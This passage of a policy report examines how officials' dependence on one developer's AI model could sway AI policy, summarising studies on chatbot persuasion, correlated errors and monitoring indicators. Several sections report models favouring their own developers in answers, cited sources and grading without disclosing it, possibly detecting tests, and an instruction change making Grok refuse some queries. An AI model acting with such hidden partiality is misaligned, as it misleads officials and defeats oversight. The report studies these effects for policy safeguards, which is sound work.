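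In another part of the experiment, volunteers asked a chatbot about unfamiliar subjects, and four in five began by asking what the subject was. On two subjects that liberals tend to support, even the neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. Of these experiments, this part comes closest to an official asking a chatbot about something new. But no comparison group read an encyclopedia article instead, so any factual introduction might have had the same effect.

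*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results. In its first study, volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Some talked to an AI model instructed to persuade them, and others talked to one of 56 elite debaters, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash bonuses. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

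In a second study, the researchers limited a model to the debaters' speed and length, about 50 words every 90 seconds. It then did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The model's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply, since its unrestricted replies averaged 294 words. Few agencies would want to limit a model this way, because officials use chatbots partly to get a lot of text quickly.

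All of these effects except the neutral chatbot's come from models that someone had told to take a side. They indicate what a developer, or anyone else who controls a model's hidden instructions, could do, but not whether Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini pushes officials in any direction without such instructions.

### Tests of whether models favour their developers

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 kinds of question, such as whether an article was correct or how it reflected on the company's chief executive. Other models graded each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourable it was.

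The researchers measured partiality as how much more favourably a company's models treated its own bad news, after allowing for differences between models, stories, questions and graders. Suppose other companies' models average 2.9 both for stories about Anthropic and for other stories. If Claude averages 3.1 for stories about Anthropic and 2.9 for the others, its answers are 0.2 points more favourable to Anthropic than expected. The scale is four points wide, so Claude's partiality is 0.2 ÷ 4 = 0.05, where 1 would mean complete favouritism.

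| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval | Equivalent on the 1-to-5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | 0.59 points |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 | 0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 | −0.04 |

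Finke and Casper found favouritism in models from four companies and none in models from the other three. The effect for OpenAI and Anthropic is too small for an official to notice in any one answer, though it could matter over thousands of answers. At each of the four companies, the newest model was the least partial. That may be real progress, or newer models may be better at detecting a test.

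One of their questions was close to AI policy. They gave DeepSeek's newest model an article in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, and asked whether the accusation was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model answered no and pointed out that OpenAI faced lawsuits over its own use of data. The researchers picked this answer as an extreme example, so it isn't typical.

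*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that resembles procurement. The researchers asked coding agents to choose the best of four answers to each of a series of questions. A single model had written all four, but the researchers labelled them at random with the names of two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models. An unbiased grader would choose each label 25% of the time.

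On mathematical questions, Anthropic's agent chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%. OpenAI's agent favoured its own company on a set of general questions, but not on the mathematical ones. Neither agent mentioned using the labels in its messages to the user. The bias disappeared in both agents when the researchers told them to load only the questions and answers. An agency that uses a model to help score AI companies' bids should therefore remove the companies' names first.

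In other tests, Betley and colleagues mentioned a company in passing. For example, a user considering investing in a company such as Anthropic asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, OpenAI's models gave about the same answer for every company, and Gemini was slightly more pessimistic when the company was Google. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude, which probably makes Claude look worse than its rivals.

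Both papers found that Claude favours Anthropic and that Gemini doesn't favour Google. Their results for OpenAI differ, perhaps because a bias appears when a model discusses a company's scandals but not when it mentions the company in passing. Neither paper measured whether models support their developers' positions on particular AI bills, which would be the most useful test for policy work.

Evidence is mixed on whether a model's general politics depend on its origin. *Large Means Left* (2025), a German study, found that models lean left but that their origin had no significant effect on how they lean. However, Finke and Casper cite research by Buyl and colleagues that found models' politics partly matched those of their creators.

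### Four ways a model can affect a memo

A model can influence which sources an official reads. In another of Betley and colleagues' tests, a user with a job offer asked for research on how much interesting work matters. One paper, on how employees can reshape their jobs, suggests that a dull job may improve. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper in terms more favourable to moving when the offer came from Anthropic. An official could check every source on such a list, find them all genuine, and still get a slanted view of the research.

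Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55% of its answers about offers from Anthropic. Most other models did so less than 1% of the time. The warning is useful, but the user still can't tell from it which papers are missing.

Some software selects what officials read before they ask a question. The US International Trade Commission says it uses Copilot for first drafts, and it also lists Meltwater as a tool for choosing news articles with AI.

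A model can also limit the options an official considers. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes people who wrote with an opinionated assistant. They accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they chose from what the assistant offered. Suppose a model suggests voluntary reports, self-certification, and audits of the largest firms as ways to check AI developers' safety claims. An official may reject the first two for good reasons and recommend the third without considering audits of all developers.

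A model's default wording can influence officials more subtly. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) notes that models tend towards particular words, tones and rhetorical patterns. Most of these habits are harmless in a memo, but a few words in a rule have legal effect. If a draft rule says "developers should publish their test results" and nobody changes "should" to "must", developers probably have no duty to publish them. Longer suggestions may have more influence, according to earlier research cited in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), and a complete draft from Gemini provides default wording for every sentence.

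Everyone who asks the same model may get the same error, which is the main concern about algorithmic monoculture. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, volunteers judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of a biased AI system. They changed their answer about 33% of the time when it disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. Judging policy is very different from judging faces, but if ten officials with the right answer gave way to a mistaken model at that rate, about three would change their minds, all in the same direction.

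### What limits a model's influence in an agency

The simplest protection is for officials to take their time. In the social media experiment, the assistant had about half as much effect on people who spent four to six minutes on their posts as on those who finished in under 160 seconds. The volunteers chose how long to spend, though, so the slower writers may already have been more careful people. The Transportation Department's plan would reduce this protection. Zerzan said it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule out of Gemini. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, and one staff member feared that their job would become proofreading.

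Legal review is a stronger check on some mistakes. A court can strike down a federal rule that doesn't rest on reasoned decision-making. A lawyer will probably notice a citation to a law that doesn't exist, or a draft with no regulation in it, but will find it much harder to notice an option the draft never mentions, unless they already know the subject.

Agencies send draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the Office of Management and Budget, and usually publish them for public comment. Companies, campaigners and academics who disagree with the model's developer have good reason to point out what a draft leaves out. Their comments are a weaker check if the agency uses the same model to summarise them. Much AI policy work, such as a senator's briefing or an agency's choice of chatbot, is never opened to public comment.

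Political direction limits the model's influence to narrower questions. If the president opposes licensing AI developers, a chatbot's summary is unlikely to get licensing adopted. It could more easily affect details that political appointees don't follow, such as which models a reporting rule covers or how long a developer has to report an incident. Those details can matter a great deal to the company that trained the model.

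Ordinary models also tend to agree with their users. The Transmitter describes a study in which 11 models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did. The same model may therefore encourage both an official who opposes audits and a colleague who wants them. That is bad for both officials' judgement, but it is also a reason to doubt that one developer's views would spread evenly through the government.

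Agencies can reduce some kinds of influence by how they set up a model. According to the Senate's memo, Copilot Chat can use only what staff put into a prompt and can't search their drives or email. An aide who pastes in five reports has therefore chosen the sources, but the model still determines what the summary leaves out.

An agency can also write standing instructions that the model receives with every question. For example, it could ask the model to list the strongest objections to each option, or to say when a question involves the model's own developer. Betley and colleagues found that the instructions Anthropic uses on Claude's website often greatly reduced a different bias, towards estimates that would trigger a donation to a good cause.

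But instructions can introduce bias just as easily. A few hidden lines were enough to do this in the experiments with social media posts and city budgets. Finke and Casper also cite a real case at xAI, whose head of engineering said that a change to Grok's instructions had made it refuse queries that surfaced sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Whoever writes an agency's instructions may therefore have as much influence over its drafts as the developer does. An agency should record every change to these instructions so that reviewers can work out which version produced a draft.

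### From volunteers to officials

Officials should be harder to influence than most volunteers, because they know more and have more to lose from a bad decision. Knowing the subject seems to help people resist persuasion, but only a little. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first two studies, the models' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But the participants were members of the public, and even the better informed may have known far less than a career specialist.

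Jakesch and colleagues also chose their subject partly because few people have entrenched views on it. Many AI policy officials do have firm views on the big questions, such as whether to regulate developers at all. But on a technical detail they first heard about that morning, they may be more like the volunteers who asked the neutral chatbot what something was.

The writing and budget experiments measured people in a single session, but an official may use one chatbot every day for years. The effects could shrink if the official learns where the model goes wrong, or grow if the official stops checking it. The volunteers also worked alone. If five people have to sign a memo, they could remove a model's bias from it, unless they all use the same model.

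An agency could measure the effect on its own staff fairly cheaply. It could give 60 policy officials the same file on a past AI proposal and randomly assign them to write a recommendation with Claude, with Gemini or with no model. Reviewers who didn't know which group had written each memo would record its recommendation, the options it considered and the objections it left out. A difference between the Claude and Gemini groups would indicate how much the choice of developer matters, and the group with no model would help to separate that from the effect of using AI at all. With 20 officials in each group, the test would detect only large differences, but several agencies could run it and combine their results.

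## What level of dependence would give one developer's model wide influence on AI policy

No one appears to have established from evidence how heavily officials must rely on one developer's model before it has wide influence on AI policy. The experiments on writing and persuasion tested individual volunteers, and agencies don't publish which models their staff used on which documents. Any estimate therefore has to rest on assumptions. The calculations below use invented numbers except where a study is named. In them, a developer's share of use within one office seems to matter more than its share across the government.

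### The average effect on officials

A developer's average effect on a group of officials is roughly:

average shift = adoption × share of use × shift per user

Adoption is the fraction of officials who use any AI model for the work. The shift per user is how far the developer's model moves a user's position on a scale from 0 to 100, such as support for compulsory audits of AI developers. If 80% of officials use AI and the model moves each of its users by 10 points, a 50% share of use moves officials' average position by 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4 points. A 90% share moves it by 7.2 points.

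A ten-point shift in support is close to what a model can produce when instructed to persuade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with an OpenAI model that argued for a particular policy. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among those who got no warning about the chatbot. But the researchers chose issues on which people had proved fairly easy to persuade.

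For some decisions the shift may be close to zero. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated AI advisers as more rational and convincing than human ones, but made much the same decisions about donating money whether they had consulted a chatbot, a person or nobody.

The shift per user matters as much as the share of use, and it is much less certain. If the model moves its users by only 1 point, a 90% share moves the average by 0.7 points. If the shift were 10 points, a 10% share would move the average by slightly more than that.

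The formula also leaves out the effect of rival models. Suppose they push their users 6 points in the same direction. The average then moves by 6.4 points when the developer has half the use and by 7.7 when it has 90%, so the larger share adds only 1.3 points instead of 3.2. If the rivals pushed as hard as the developer's model but in the opposite direction, an even split would cancel out the effect.

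This formula has no threshold above which influence becomes wide. Each additional ten percentage points of share adds the same 0.8 points, whether the developer starts from 10% or 80%.

### The chance that nobody reads independently

The review of a document is a better place to look for a threshold, because one person's mistake matters less if the next person can catch it. Suppose four people handle each document: one does the research, one writes the draft, one checks the law and one approves it. With 80% adoption and a 50% share, each has a 40% chance of using the developer's model. If use is spread at random, the chance that all four use it is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. If the share rises to 90%, which is less than double, the chance rises about tenfold, to 0.72⁴, or 27%.

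But agencies usually choose their staff's tools, so colleagues' choices aren't random. Suppose half the agencies use this developer's model exclusively and the other half never use it. Its share across the government is still 50%. Inside the agencies that use it, the chance that all four people use it is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Across the government, the chance is about 20%, eight times what it would be if the same amount of use were spread at random.

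| How officials use the developer's model | Two people handle the document | Four people | Six people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% share, spread at random | 16% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% share, spread at random | 52% | 27% | 14% |
| Half the agencies use it exclusively: inside them | 64% | 41% | 26% |
| Half the agencies use it exclusively: whole government | 32% | 20% | 13% |

When six people are involved in a review, a developer that is the only vendor at half the agencies damages the review's independence nearly as much as one with 90% of all use spread at random. As with the HHI, a government-wide figure would not show this.

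The 41% could be too low, because adoption also clusters. If 80% of offices use AI for everything and the rest never use it, the chance inside the exclusive agencies is 80%. The 41% could also be much too high, because the calculation counts a lawyer as a Claude user even if she only asks Claude to fix the punctuation and then reads the whole draft herself, which still makes her an independent reader.

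### When there is no time to switch

An office that discovers a problem with its model can still correct course if it has enough time. Dependence binds when:

time to notice the problem + time to replace the model > time left before the decision

The Transportation Department's target for producing a draft rule is 30 days. An office with that target that could switch models in about two weeks, as the State Department did, would have to notice the problem in roughly the first two weeks. An office that needed the Pentagon's 220 days to switch could not do so before the draft was due.

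An agency may take longer to notice a model's favouritism than to switch vendors. An official who reads one slanted summary has nothing to compare it with, and Finke and Casper warn that the favouritism they measured is undetectable in normal use and shows up only in fairly large statistical tests.

Officials can also work without a model. An aide whose briefing is due tomorrow can't replace the office's chatbot tonight, but if she knows the subject, she can write the briefing herself. Dependence therefore constrains an office only if its staff can neither switch models nor finish the work themselves in time. That is more likely in an office that has cut jobs or shortened deadlines because it has AI.

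### When a few people write the drafts

An average across officials counts each one equally, but a few people may write most of the text. Suppose a policy office has 50 staff who all use AI, and two of them draft its rules. The two drafters use Gemini and the other 48 use ChatGPT. Gemini's share of users is 4%, so if it shifts each of its users by 10 points, the average official moves by only 0.4 points. But every rule starts as a Gemini draft. If Gemini shifts the draft by 10 points and reviewers undo 30% of that, the final rule still moves by 7 points.

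Drafters also have good reason to use AI. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) lists several uses in policymaking and suggests that the models are currently perhaps best at drafting.

A developer's influence on policy depends on what drafters leave to its model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that programmers who used AI assistants converged on common defaults for the choices they delegated, while the choices they made themselves stayed diverse. By analogy, a drafter who decides on the policy and asks the model for wording would give the developer influence mainly over the wording, whereas one who asks the model how to define a "large" AI developer has delegated part of the policy.

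### Different developers, similar mistakes

The evidence suggests that a person who uses another developer's model brings a view that is only partly independent, whereas the calculations so far assume that it is fully independent.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. On another set of questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models matched 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% by chance.

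A shared developer raised these figures by only two to seven percentage points. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same tendency among 130 models.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested more recent models on maths, science and general knowledge. Among the 15 models in one pool, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 if they came from different developers and 0.53 if they came from the same one. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models failed on exactly the same questions, and 0 that their failures were unrelated.

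Suppose these figures held for policy work, and each model missed an important objection in 10% of drafts. Two unrelated models would both miss it in 1% of drafts. Two models from different developers would both miss it in

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.46 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.1%

of drafts. For two different models from the same developer the figure is 5.8%, and for one model used twice it is close to 10%. A second model would catch about half of what the first one missed, and it would hardly matter whether another company had made it. Policy work may differ from maths and science questions, but nobody seems to have measured the equivalent correlation for it.

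Adding more models helps less and less. Chen also gave a set of maths problems to 67 models from 21 developers, and all of them failed on the same 5.2%. An agency couldn't have got those problems right by choosing among the models' answers. That is only 17 problems, though, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

Shared errors reduce the number of independent opinions a group of models provides. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) tested seven models with an average error correlation of 0.285 and estimated that they were equivalent to 7 ÷ (1 + 6 × 0.285), or about 2.6, independent models. The seven models' most common answer was right 89% of the time, compared with 95% for the best single model. The paper recommends keeping the models' answers separate and examining the disagreements. For an agency, that would mean having an official resolve the disagreements.

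Policy questions seldom have a single correct answer. The closest test in that respect is *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026), which used a clinical task with no uniquely correct interpretation. Sixteen models from ten families produced less variety than two independent contributors would have. This is partly because the task required each model to choose a framework from a fixed list and write in its terms.

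Models seem to agree even more closely when they forecast world events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) put 568 yes-or-no questions to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average error correlation of 0.77. That probably overstates how alike the models are. If two forecasters gave every event a 50% chance, both would be 50 points too high whenever the event didn't happen and 50 points too low whenever it did. Their errors would match perfectly even if they had reasoned in different ways.

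Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had picked up the models' errors and found none. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

### Choosing a useful second model

Whether two models come from different companies is a poor guide to whether one will catch the other's mistakes. In a fact-checking experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model from Google and a Qwen model from Alibaba made errors that were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes.

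Some models do add something to a group. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) assembled teams of forecasting models and found GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro largely interchangeable. Although Grok 4 was the third-best forecaster alone, it added more to the team because its forecasts were less correlated with theirs. But a model that differs by leaving things out, as Grok did in Carvão and colleagues' test, isn't much of a check on the others.

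Officials may also mistake different wording for a second opinion. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models' answers to open-ended questions. On their scale, 1 means that two models' answers differ no more than repeated answers from one model, and 0 means that they differ as much as randomly paired answers to various questions. Overall meaning scored 0.91, but one measure of shared wording scored 0.34. From 2024 to 2026, the models became less alike on 14 of the 21 measures that changed clearly, though their answers became more alike in overall meaning. Two models' summaries of the same public comments could therefore look independent and still leave out the same objection.

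Researchers disagree about how far this convergence goes. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) studied more than 70 models and reported very similar answers to open-ended questions. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reply that answers to the same question score as similar even when they express different ideas, and that the original study did not compare the models' answers with human ones. They still found some convergence in their own tests. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, four in five answers compared it to a river.

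Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. An official who asks one model for several different ways to regulate AI developers might therefore get some of the variety that a contract with a second vendor is supposed to provide.

A second developer's model should be more useful against favouritism. Claude may be lenient towards Anthropic, but there is no obvious reason ChatGPT would be. Finke and Casper therefore advise journalists and researchers to use more than one company's models, or none, for politically sensitive work. Using several models helps less where developers want the same thing. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all prefer lighter reporting duties, and their models reflect that, comparing the models won't reveal it.

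### Whether officials discount the advice

Officials know that OpenAI makes ChatGPT, so they may discount what it tells them about OpenAI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, labeling the chatbot as AI made no meaningful difference to its effect on people, but showing them its goal and instructions cut that effect from 12.6 points to 6.3. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party, which reduced its influence on them by 28%.

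A 90% share of use for one developer's model would move the average by 7.2 points if officials did not discount the model's output, by 5.2 points if they discounted it by 28%, and by 3.6 points if they discounted it by half.

Warnings can also have very little effect. In a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that 55.5% of people chose a sponsored product even though they knew the chatbot would promote some products and saw those products labelled.

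An official who distrusts everything a model says about its developer will also sometimes reject good advice. DiGiuseppe and Robison had instructed ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the consensus among economists, so their warning made people less likely to give up a mistaken belief.

Officials can discount advice that favours a model's developer only if they recognise the bias. Most would be wary if ChatGPT argued against regulating OpenAI, but fewer would notice if it suggested a reporting threshold that happened to exempt most of OpenAI's products.

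A model's reasoning may not reveal that it favours its developer. In one test by Betley and colleagues, two Claude models favoured Anthropic when a user quoted a post that tagged the company, and their reasoning mostly didn't mention a conflict of interest. Telling a model to be fair doesn't reliably fix this. In another test, that instruction stopped Anthropic's coding agent from showing favouritism, but not OpenAI's. An office could check its own model by asking the same policy questions several times with the companies' names swapped.

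### Indicators for offices that work on AI policy

An office that works on AI policy could track five measures. The levels suggested for closer review are judgements based on the calculations above, and no study has tested them.

| Indicator | Data source | Public today? | Level for closer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest developer's share of the office's AI-assisted policy work | Billing records and usage logs, by office and developer | No; some AI inventories name a vendor | 70% |
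| First drafts written with that developer's model | A short note kept with each document | No | 50% |
| Documents on which everyone involved used the same developer's model | The same notes | No | 10% |
| Time needed to replace the main model | A yearly drill with another model | No; court records give some shutdown dates from 2026 | Half the time allowed for the office's most urgent regular decision |
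| Main model's serious omissions that the backup model repeats | Past documents with known objections, run through both models | No | 50% |

The 70% level comes from the review calculation. With 80% adoption and four people per document, a 70% share gives a chance of (0.8 × 0.7)⁴, or about one in ten, that all four use that developer's model. In an office where everyone uses AI, a 56% share would give the same chance, so the level should be lower there. One in ten is a choice, and an office that writes binding rules might prefer one in twenty.

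If one developer's model produces more than half of the first drafts, a typical document starts with that company's default wording. A sensible limit for replacing a model is half the available time, because staff need the rest to redo the affected work. The limit for repeated omissions comes from Chen's correlation, which implies that a second developer's model would repeat about 51% of the main model's mistakes. A backup that repeats more than that is hardly worth paying for as a check, but it may still be useful if the main vendor fails.

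Small offices should expect some false alarms. If an office samples 40 documents a year and 5% of all its documents lack an independent reader, the sample will include four or more such documents, and so reach the 10% level, about one year in seven. Reaching a level is therefore a reason to look at the documents, but it is not a reason to cancel a contract.

If too many documents have no independent reader, the office can have one person on each document read the original sources and the draft without using a model, which doesn't require another vendor.
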